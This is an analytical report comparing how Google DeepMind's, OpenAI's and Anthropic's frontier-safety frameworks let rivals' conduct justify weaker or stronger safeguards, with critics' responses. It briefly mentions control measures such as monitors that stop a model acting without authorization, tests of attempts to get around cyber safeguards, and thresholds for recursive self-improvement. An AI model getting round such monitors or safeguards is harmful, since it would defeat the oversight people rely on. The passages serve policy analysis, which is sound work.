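Williams and colleagues, also at GovAI, criticised the companies' reasoning in October 2025, a month after version 3.0 was published. They noted that Anthropic and OpenAI gave some justification for comparing themselves with competitors, but that the other companies gave no detailed justification. Google DeepMind's case in version 3.0 is indeed little more than the general argument about public goods and two remarks in brackets, one on added risk and one on the limited benefit of better security.

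Safeguards could decline in two ways. In the first, a single careless developer sets off a rapid race to the bottom as others cut their safeguards to keep up. In the second, many companies each accept a small increase in risk that looks reasonable by itself, and the total risk grows without anyone deciding that it should. The "may depend" sentence in version 2.0 created a risk of the first kind, because a failure by others could have put the whole framework in doubt. Since September 2025 the second has been the more serious concern, because Google DeepMind can now make the comparison with rivals separately for each model. If several companies match one another's security, none of them has to improve it first.

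Whether the company would let the total climb depends on what it means by "acceptable," and it has not defined that as any particular level of harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of disaster from advanced AI, complained in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that none of the companies' frameworks state how much remaining risk would be acceptable.

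Google DeepMind did not answer these criticisms when it revised the framework six months after the GovAI brief. None of the six changes it listed was about rivals, and Flynn and colleagues' announcement, which the company updated the same day, does not mention the comparisons either.

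## When may OpenAI lower its safeguards because of another developer?

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had no clause about rivals. Since April 2025, the framework has let OpenAI lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then meet three conditions, including a public acknowledgment. The framework also lets staff consider other companies' models when they judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and the three conditions do not apply to that judgment.

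### The 2023 limits

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Staff would grade each model before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if its grade with safeguards was medium or lower, and would keep developing it only if that grade was high or lower.

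Both limits applied whatever other companies did. Even if a competitor had released a model that could teach a biology student to make a pathogen, OpenAI would have had to reduce its own model's risk to medium before release. OpenAI did compare models with existing resources, grading a model low for weapons if it was about as useful as textbooks or a search engine. It did not specify whether a rival's chatbot would count as one, which left a little room for argument. Otherwise it mentioned other developers only to credit their safety policies and encourage more of them.

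OpenAI could still have rewritten the limits because of a rival. Under its governance rules (OpenAI, 2023), any team could propose a change to the framework, with the evidence for and against it. Leadership would decide, and the board could overrule them. OpenAI promised to keep records of these decisions for the board and staff, but did not promise to tell the public.

The beta also called for safety drills at least once a year, partly to see how the company would respond to an emergency under "the pressures of our business or our culture." In the 2025 revision that added the clause about rivals, OpenAI gave these drills a lower priority and put more effort into continuous red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards.

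### What sets off the clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI may release a model past the High threshold once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development for a model past the Critical threshold.

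OpenAI's competitor-contingency clause is section 4.3, "Marginal risk." It applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system past either threshold "without instituting comparable safeguards to the ones we have committed to." OpenAI reasons that this could significantly raise the baseline risk and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce it.

OpenAI's trigger is easier to meet than the one in Anthropic's 2024 footnote in that OpenAI need not find that the rival poses a serious risk to the world. A rival model that only just passed OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, with somewhat weaker filters than OpenAI promises for its own models, might be enough. But the trigger is harder to meet in that the event must already have happened, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was about to cross a threshold.

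*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement published the same day as the framework, mentions only a rival that "releases a high-risk system," as does the framework's change log. The clause itself also covers a rival that develops such a system without releasing it.

The difference could matter. The public cannot use an unreleased model to make a weapon, so it adds little to the baseline risk of misuse unless someone steals it. A rival running a dangerous research model internally with poor oversight would be alarming, but it would not make weaker filters on ChatGPT any safer. It's hard to think of a case where an internal model should lead OpenAI to relax its safeguards, and the word "develop" may just be loose drafting. OpenAI's first condition, which concerns added risk, should rule out most cases where relaxing safeguards would be unjustified.

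### Confirming it

OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has done this. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind set itself such a standard before 2026. But OpenAI did not say what rigorous confirmation involves, and it did not require a written report or an outside assessor.

OpenAI's procedure for its own models gives some idea of what rigour would mean. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses and record the results in a Capabilities Report. If the results are unclear, the company can order a "deep dive," which might include laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. OpenAI could do most of this with a rival's model if its weights were public. If the rival offered the model only through its own service, refusals could hide the model's abilities. OpenAI could not test an unreleased model at all.

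OpenAI would have to show both that a rival's model had a dangerous ability and that the rival's safeguards were not comparable to its own. The rival might announce the dangerous ability itself, as OpenAI did with Astra. The lack of comparable safeguards is harder to show, since companies keep many of their safeguards secret.

According to the announcement, OpenAI would also confirm "that the risk landscape has actually changed." This requires more than the clause does, because a rival could cross a threshold with weak safeguards without making the world much more dangerous. For example, its model might be expensive and little used, or other models might already offer the same help.

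### The three conditions

Once it has confirmed the facts, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area." The limit to one capability area improves on Anthropic's footnote, which did not tie the weaker safeguards to the threshold that the rival had crossed. If a rival released a cyber model without adequate safeguards, for example, OpenAI could not relax its protections against biological weapons in response. Within an area, though, OpenAI did not require the two models to be at the same capability level, so a rival's High model could in theory justify weaker safeguards on an OpenAI model rated Critical. The word "accordingly" suggests that any change should be proportionate.

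OpenAI may make the change only if it assesses that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm." This limits only the increase in risk, although the word "overall" makes it sound like a limit on absolute risk. The second fireworks seller could argue that she meets this condition, because she would add only three injuries to the existing 100. OpenAI makes the assessment itself, gives no figure for "meaningfully," and does not say whether several small changes would count together.

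OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment. Anthropic's footnote instead required an acknowledgment of the overall level of AI risk. OpenAI's requirement is narrower but more specific, and harder to meet with a general remark about the dangers of AI. OpenAI did not promise to name the rival or estimate the harm. The framework does not specify when the acknowledgment must come, although the announcement suggests that it would come before the change.

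The last condition requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer," to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety," and to share information that supports its claim that they are. No other clause from before 2026 sets a minimum relative to another developer's safeguards.

The requirement that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's guarantees little when that developer's safeguards are weak. If a company released the weights of a model past the High threshold for biological weapons with no filters, almost any filter on ChatGPT would be more protective, and only the condition about added risk would hold OpenAI to a higher standard. OpenAI's argument that its own safeguards make little difference would also be strongest in this case. If the other developer's safeguards were only slightly weaker than OpenAI's, OpenAI would have little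 room to relax its own.

OpenAI wrote that it would "keep" its safeguards above the rival's. Taken literally, this would require OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards if the rival did. OpenAI did not say what happens when several rivals have weak safeguards, so it could presumably compare itself with the one with the weakest.

Two companies could also misjudge each other. Each might see the other's filters but not its monitoring or its checks on customers, conclude that its own protection was stronger, and lower it a little, believing that it was still above the floor. Sharing information is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI did not specify what it would share or with whom. Findings from an independent body that could inspect both companies would be more convincing than a statement from either. OpenAI would probably have to identify the rival to someone to validate its claim, since nobody can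 check a comparison with an unnamed company.

### Counting rivals without the clause

OpenAI can also take rivals into account under section 4.2, which comes just before the clause. The section explains how the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group considers how capable the model is, how it could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work, and "the baseline risk from other deployments." To assess that baseline risk, it reviews other companies' released models that have crossed the thresholds, along with any public evidence of their safeguards.

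| | Marginal-risk clause (4.3) | Baseline-risk factor (4.2) |
|---|---|---|
| What the other developer has done | Developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Released a model past one of the thresholds |
| Evidence | "Rigorously confirm" | A review, including any public evidence of safeguards |
| What changes | The safeguards that OpenAI requires | Whether a model's safeguards count as sufficient |
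| Limit on risk | No meaningful increase in overall risk | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Relative floor | More protective than the rival | None |
| Public acknowledgment | Required | Not required |

A hypothetical example shows how the factor could work. OpenAI has a new model past the High threshold for biological weapons, and skilled testers get around its filters in one attempt out of fifty. If no other model offered the same help, the Safety Advisory Group might decide that this rate was too high and ask for better filters. If two models offering that help were free to download, the group might reason that an attacker would use one of those instead, and approve the same filters. OpenAI would then have released a model with weaker protection because of its rivals. But because the requirement was only to minimize the risk sufficiently, OpenAI would not have adjusted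 it, and on that reading would have nothing to acknowledge.

A company that wanted to respond to a careless rival could avoid section 4.3's requirements to confirm the facts rigorously, admit the change in public and prove that it was still safer than the rival. It could instead count the rival's model as one factor among four, which weakens section 4.3 a good deal. This easier course would be tempting, and the people taking it might not think of it as lowering safeguards.

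OpenAI did not explain how the baseline relates to section 4.3, but it seems to have meant the baseline to count in every decision. Its change log describes a focus on marginal risk that takes account of "other systems available on the market," and then, separately, an approach for when another company releases a dangerous system. One could still argue that section 4.3 is the specific rule for careless rivals and should override a general list of factors, as a specific rule often does in law. Under that reading, which would make the two sections fit together, the baseline would help staff to understand the threat, but any decision to accept weaker safeguards because of it would have to go through section 4.3.

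The quieter route has some checks. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publish its reasoning for the decision to deploy, so a careful reader might be able to tell if a rival's model had been the deciding factor. OpenAI may redact or summarize these disclosures to protect its intellectual property or for safety. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. The group may consider only models that have already been released, so a rival's internal project does not count here, although it does under section 4.3.

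The baseline also cannot change whether a model reaches a threshold that requires safeguards. OpenAI measures the help a model gives to would-be makers of biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and gains in AI research against 2024. Rivals' later models can therefore affect only which safeguards OpenAI needs.

### Who decides

Section 4.3 does not name anyone who must approve an adjustment, so the general rules in Appendix B presumably apply. Under those rules, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the matter and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster." Leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms.

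The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review a decision to lower safeguards, and the board can reverse it. The board would have to step in afterwards, whereas Anthropic's 2024 footnote would have required its board to approve lower safeguards beforehand. OpenAI's board may also know less than it did in 2023, when OpenAI promised that the board would receive appropriate documentation "without needing to proactively ask" and that the chair of the advisory group would share each case with it. In 2025 OpenAI promised only that the committee would have visibility into the process and could require reports. It also dropped its commitment to consult the board when appointing the advisory group.

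This probably matters most for the baseline-risk factor, because the board would notice a public acknowledgment under section 4.3 anyway but might overlook a sentence about other companies' models in an internal assessment.

### The criticism in April 2025

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Fortune, 2025), Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI "would even consider releasing a model" that presented critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. They wrote that the company had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

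The clause covers Critical systems as well as High ones, and its text does not rule out releasing a Critical system because of another developer. However, the 2025 framework had no Critical safeguards for OpenAI to lower, only an instruction to halt development until the company had specified some. It is unclear whether a halt counts as a safeguard that OpenAI could "adjust".

In other ways, their summary is misleading. It leaves out the confirmation and the three conditions, and it compares two different kinds of rating. The medium limit of 2023 applied to a model with its safeguards in place, while the High and Critical ratings of 2025 describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds any. Under both versions, OpenAI could release a very capable model if its safeguards worked well enough, even if no rival had released one first. It released Astra in 2026 on the grounds that its safeguards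 were sufficient.

The article also quoted the announcement's sentence that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system. It left out the next sentence, which lists the conditions for doing so, so its readers would have thought OpenAI had set none.

Two critics quoted by Goldman and Kahn predicted a race to the bottom. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, said that the race was "speeding up" and that companies were openly trying to build uncontrollable AI. His complaint is more about the industry than the clause, and it can't be confirmed or refuted from the clause's wording. The relative floor partly addresses the worry about a race to the bottom, since OpenAI may not lower its safeguards below its rival's. But OpenAI may lower them most of the way to that level, and other companies could then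 cite OpenAI to justify lowering theirs.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone," and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. The text supports the first claim, since OpenAI calls the framework a living document and its leadership can change it, but that was equally true in 2023, before the clause existed. The second claim goes further than the wording, because losing customers to a rival is not a trigger. It is a claim about how executives will behave, and the clause offers little reassurance to a critic who believes it, because those executives interpret the clause themselves.

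Most of the other complaints in the article concerned OpenAI's decision to stop treating persuasion as a category of severe risk. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was "overall happy" to see an updated framework but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. He had a point, because OpenAI promised in the beta to test versions fine-tuned for misuse, while the 2025 text mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what testers should do when the company plans to release a model's weights.

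*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post by a critic of the company on the discussion forum LessWrong, takes the most favourable view of the clause. It calls the marginal-risk section good and singles out the promise to stay more protective than the rival and share evidence of it. Its author does not trust OpenAI to keep that promise, but thinks that making it in public is better than the alternative. The author also suggests that the section might make it easier for OpenAI to admit it if its safeguards ever fell short.

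That last idea is appealing because a company with a respectable way to confess may be more likely to do so than one that has to break its own rules first. But the post does not discuss the baseline-risk factor, which lets OpenAI accept weaker safeguards without confessing at all. It does show why that factor matters so much. In the author's view, a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk means very little, because it would be the right standard at any level of danger. If the standard is that loose, the factors used to judge it, including other companies' models, have a lot of influence.

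The author also expects OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wants, and doubts that the advisory group, the board committee or the board could successfully object. The framework gives the board the power to reverse a decision, but the author doubts that the board would use it.

### Astra and the missing update

In April 2025 OpenAI had no model at the Critical level, and it wrote that it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model." On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Eleven days later it wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. On September 1 it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and its announcement still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. It released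 the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

So OpenAI did not make the update before the first Critical model, or before that model's release. It had written only that it expected to make one, which is weaker than a promise. But it had stated the rule about halting more firmly, and it isn't obvious that OpenAI followed it. The company paused only part of its work on Astra and continued the rest on a smaller scale under stricter controls. On August 28 it restarted a large training run it had paused. OpenAI could answer that the stricter controls were the missing Critical standard, and that the rule did not require it to write them into the framework. Its August and September posts describe the controls in some detail.

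OpenAI still seems to be rewriting its Preparedness Framework and does not appear to have issued a new version by November 18. On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It added that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices," which may or may not be the new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still sorts dangerous abilities into the three areas from 2025. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the next day, describes the company's safeguards from research to release.

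Until OpenAI updates the framework, the 2025 clause applies to a situation that its drafters expected to have dealt with already. A rival triggers the clause by lacking safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has "committed to," but at the Critical level the framework's only such commitment is the halt. OpenAI would have to compare the rival's safeguards with those it used for Astra, which included limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first and using monitors that automatically stop the model if it seems to be acting without authorization.

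It would be difficult to show that these safeguards were more protective than a rival's. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another company's figure from its own tests would not be comparable. OpenAI is working with industry partners on a common system for rating such attempts, which could eventually provide a firmer basis for comparing safeguards.

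The coming rewrite of the framework could change these provisions. Constantin reported that most of the framework dates from December 2023, but the passages about rivals do not, and OpenAI might reconsider them separately. In its August announcement, OpenAI discussed monitoring, alignment and security but did not mention whether either passage would stay.

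## How did Anthropic's 2026 policy change the role of rivals?

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy required strong safeguards on dangerous models, but a careless rival could give the company a reason to lower them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises more modest safeguards whatever other companies do. It promises to hold a model back until stronger safeguards are in place only if it is clearly ahead of its rivals, or if all the rivals close to it are careful too. It can also cite the risk from other companies' models to justify going ahead, but it must then explain its decision publicly and may need the consent of its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

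### Plans and recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still committed the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, except as the footnote about rivals allowed. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces this promise with a table of four capability thresholds. For each threshold, the table gives Anthropic's own plan, which the company expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do, and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

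For models that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, Anthropic will keep its existing ASL-3 protections, which it expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry. For models that could help well-resourced teams develop new kinds of weapons, it plans to extend the same protections to more uses. Its recommendation for the industry goes further and would probably require security near RAND's level 4.

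Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its plans for itself differ most on automated AI research. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither a major state nor the developer's own staff could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, with controls that bind even the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, log and analyse its critical AI development work, assess its models' alignment, and get better at finding weaknesses in its safeguards. Completing this plan would not guarantee that Anthropic could make the argument it recommends.

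GovAI describes the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and could lower it if competitors did not match it. Now it starts from a lower level and raises it if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, so the change affects its commitments for future models.

The new starting point matters most when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing, which is probably most of the time. In that situation, the 2024 footnote gave the company no reason to lower its safeguards, whereas version 3.0 does not require it to raise them.

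### The collective-action argument

Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. Its old policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. But the public faces the combined risk from all of them, which Anthropic says could rise if a careful developer paused alone and careless ones set the pace. Anthropic concludes that it should promise only what makes sense for one company acting alone, and pursue the rest by setting an example, solving technical problems and lobbying.

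Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, gives a more detailed case in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, speaking for himself rather than the company. He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach thresholds that called for protecting their weights from state-backed hackers. He saw no way to be ready in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. RAND says its highest security level, level 5, is not currently possible.

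Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would alarm anyone, because a company can lose the ability to show that a risk is low long before it can show that the risk is high. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices make weapons. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that a company pausing in this "grey zone" would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

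Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 is good evidence that the grey zone exists. The company's claim about how others would react to a pause is a forecast, and it would have borne the burden of testing that forecast itself.

Karnofsky's account is also in tension with the official one. Anthropic calls the situation a collective action problem, which suggests that developers would hold back if they could trust each other to do the same. Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, and he doesn't think the race is mainly a coordination problem. If he is right, a promise that depends on every competitor being careful will seldom take effect.

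### When Anthropic promises to do more

Appendix A of the policy lists three situations in which rivals' conduct adds to what Anthropic owes.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as long as it believes that it has a significant lead |
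| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Overall protection at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it matches them |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that the safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's own, and that Anthropic could adopt it for similar effort or cost | A significant effort to match or beat it | Not necessarily |

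When Anthropic is in the lead, its promise to delay begins only if it has clear evidence about every competitor, but ends as soon as it stops believing that its lead is significant. The policy does not define "significant." Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs nine months to finish a convincing safety argument. It would start by delaying, but once rivals had cut its lead to perhaps two months, it could decide that the lead was no longer significant and go ahead with the argument unfinished. The promise therefore gives Anthropic some extra time for safety, but no more than the length of its lead.

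If its competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises that its own safeguards will be at least as strong as theirs. This is the closest any of the three companies has come to promising to be careful if everyone else is. But the promise no longer applies if even one rival that is about to build highly capable models has weak safeguards, however good the others' are. A rival that kept its safeguards secret for good security reasons could have the same effect, since Anthropic would lack strong evidence about them. Anthropic admits that it will often have too little information to tell which situation it is in, and hopes that developers will invest in showing one another that they are safe.

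The promise to match a single better safeguard is weaker but could apply today, because it does not depend on anyone having a highly capable model. OpenAI's token-by-token monitoring of its training runs might qualify if it worked significantly better than what Anthropic uses. GovAI thinks the promise encourages companies to compete on safety and wants others to copy it. But Anthropic could easily avoid having to match a safeguard, because the promise excludes any that would cost Anthropic much more than it cost the competitor.

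Karnofsky describes the appendix as an attempt to signal intentions and thinks that "both the downsides and upsides" are pretty low. He says it doesn't go further because Anthropic knows little about its competitors' safeguards, or about their models while those are still in training or internal use. A promise to pause whenever it lacked information could commit Anthropic to a large sacrifice that nobody thought was a good idea.

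### What counts as "highly capable"

Both promises to delay depend on the term "highly capable." In version 3.0, this meant a model that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as weapons development or AI itself. For the time being, Anthropic would test only for AI research, by asking whether a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. A model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen but could not do much research would not be highly capable, so neither promise would require Anthropic to delay it, whatever its rivals did.

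Readers found the test ambiguous, and Anthropic reworded it five weeks later in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). A company now meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of nine times. Because progress compounds, two such years would bring a gain of 81 times, so doubling the pace means achieving that gain in a single year.

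In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) raised the threshold. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, and the trend must look likely to speed up further, whereas previously it was enough that it could speed up. The threshold would not be met if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown from other causes, so that progress held steady. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a loop. That aim is reasonable, but the higher threshold also postpones the point at which the promises to delay can begin.

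Anthropic's determination in November that it had met the threshold may have brought that point forward. The determination doesn't exactly match Appendix A, because it was about a trend and the appendix refers to a model. But the lead scenario covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop," and the company based its determination partly on the models it expects to build. According to Zinner, Anthropic said in its filing only that it was still evaluating the implications.

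### The careless rival

None of the three situations covers the one that prompted the rewrite, in which another developer is about to finish a highly capable model with weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic need not delay, because it is not clearly in the lead, or match its competitors, because they are not all careful. The appendix requires only that it carry out its own plans and try to adopt any better safeguard it sees at another company.

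The 2024 footnote covered this rival and formally required more of Anthropic, which had to lobby the US government if it lowered its safeguards in response. The 2026 policy has no higher safeguards to lower, so Anthropic needs no exception. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is now willing to cross dangerous thresholds first, even if the risk it adds is not small, unless others have explicitly committed to do otherwise. That is a fair reading of what happens in a close race, but it omits Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead. However, a company that crosses a threshold just before its rivals would probably not count as clearly ahead.

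### Proceeding because of other companies' risk

In such a case, Anthropic's obligation is mostly to explain itself. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. For each kind of threat, it must estimate the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and it must explain whether the benefits justify the risk overall.

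In the 2026 policy, Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. In the 2024 footnote, it promised an acknowledgment only if it lowered its safeguards, but the new promise applies whether or not it has changed anything.

Anthropic has further duties if it determines that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of absolute risk across the industry, and if it justifies going ahead partly by what it calls a marginal risk analysis. It must then publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe any benefits of continuing, including for safety research and policy, and report what it did to raise public awareness of the risks and to encourage regulation.

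Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own risks are relatively lower in light of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems." The word "unavoidably" matters because two developers could each treat the other's risks as unavoidable, even though both might add safeguards if either went first. Anthropic does not say how it would decide that a rival's risk was unavoidable, or whether its own decision to proceed might be part of the reason.

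The approval rules are stricter than before. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to move forward, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust, which can now refuse. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind gives a comparable body a veto over decisions based on what rivals do.

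There are some gaps in this procedure:

- The duty to analyse competitors begins only when Anthropic determines that absolute risk is high. If Karnofsky is right that developers will spend a long time unable to show that risk is either low or high, that moment may come late.
- The Trust approves a report, which may not coincide with a release. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model, but the policy does not say that the Trust must approve it.
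- The Trust's consent is not needed to remove the rule. The board can change any part of the policy after consulting the Trust.

Anthropic must get an external review only if a report covers highly capable models and omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. A report that relied heavily on rivals' conduct would not need a review for that reason alone.

### Changes since February

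Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February 2026 without changing the three situations or the marginal-risk procedure. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, which could help trustees decide whether an argument about rivals is sound. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold now measures a model's help against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's newer model cannot keep Anthropic's below it. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has had to disclose the existence of every redaction in a public Risk Report, so readers will know if part of an analysis of competitors is missing.

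The change most relevant to rivals came in version 3.1. Readers had wondered whether Anthropic's promises to delay in some situations implied that it would not pause in others. Anthropic added that it can still choose not to train or release a model in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic says it was only clarifying what was already true, and the addition gives it no new duty. GovAI thinks it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not carry out its own plans.

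On November 30, 2026, Anthropic did hold back a model, in the pause on releases that Eadicicco reported. Accounts differ on exactly what it held back. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay that could be extended if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next flagship model. In the essay announcing the move, Amodei presents the company's recent actions as voluntary first steps toward legislation he would like to see, not as something its policy required.

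### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The complaint that drew the most attention was that Anthropic had gone back on its word. Mowshowitz reproduces an old exchange in which a critic said the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently had not read the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic benefited from the impression that it would not move them. He compares this to an earlier belief, also common among people who follow the company, that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

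Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic was right to admit the change early, but that a company loses trust when it breaks its word, even for a good reason. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should have kept a bad promise, and says that almost nobody does. He concludes that the policy now contains "no commitments, only statements of intent."

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so because of other developers. He accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he thinks readers should judge a revision on its merits, since rigid promises about a fast-changing technology can commit a company to things that don't make anyone safer. He also denies that Anthropic can change its policy whenever it likes, since he had pushed for this revision for a year.

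GovAI, whose first reaction to the rewrite was rather negative, came round to a similar view. It argues that Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had kept the promise and paused. If Anthropic had kept the promise but used the exception for rivals, it would have had an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. GovAI prefers what Anthropic did, which was to drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency in return. This is a good argument for making the change openly, but a weaker one for thinking the new promises are more reliable than the old ones, since a company that revised its policy when compliance became too burdensome could do so again.

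### The example to other companies

Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. GovAI worries that they will cite Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything like its Risk Reports. Mowshowitz expects other companies to be less willing to make sacrifices for safety now that a careful company has endorsed the logic of racing.

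Karnofsky thinks that little was lost, because he doesn't believe any leading company would pause for long because of such a policy. He thinks dropping the promise at the last moment, with a dangerous model waiting, would have sent a worse signal, that companies can scrap commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. He would prefer companies to compete on the quality of their published risk assessments. So far there is little sign of the decline that GovAI feared. When Google DeepMind revised its framework two months later, it kept its comparisons with rivals and, if anything, tightened their wording. But that is only one company, and the pressure to weaken commitments will be greater when safeguards cost more.

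GovAI also objected that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more to promote it. In his November essay, Amodei outlines a law with risk assessments, outside testing and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

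That position has not satisfied the company's critics. As Anthropic prepared for its stock-market debut in November, the Future of Life Institute published a statement in which leading figures condemn the company's "reckless race to recursive self-improvement." Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the institute and its president, Max Tegmark, object that Anthropic is racing toward AI that can build itself.

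Anthropic has always been open about building a technology it considers dangerous, and it explains this choice with the collective-action argument. The criticism does more damage to the part of that argument Anthropic used to justify the rewrite, which was the danger that developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That justification weakens as Anthropic itself comes closer to setting the pace.

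### Who judges the rivals?

Anthropic itself decides whether it is in the lead, whether its competitors are careful and whether their risk is unavoidable, and it has a commercial interest in all three answers. Mowshowitz fears that pointing to worse companies will become an excuse for going ahead almost regardless of the risk. GovAI has a milder complaint, that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. GovAI suggests some easy remedies, such as a minimum budget for safety goals or board approval for any model above a certain level of ability.

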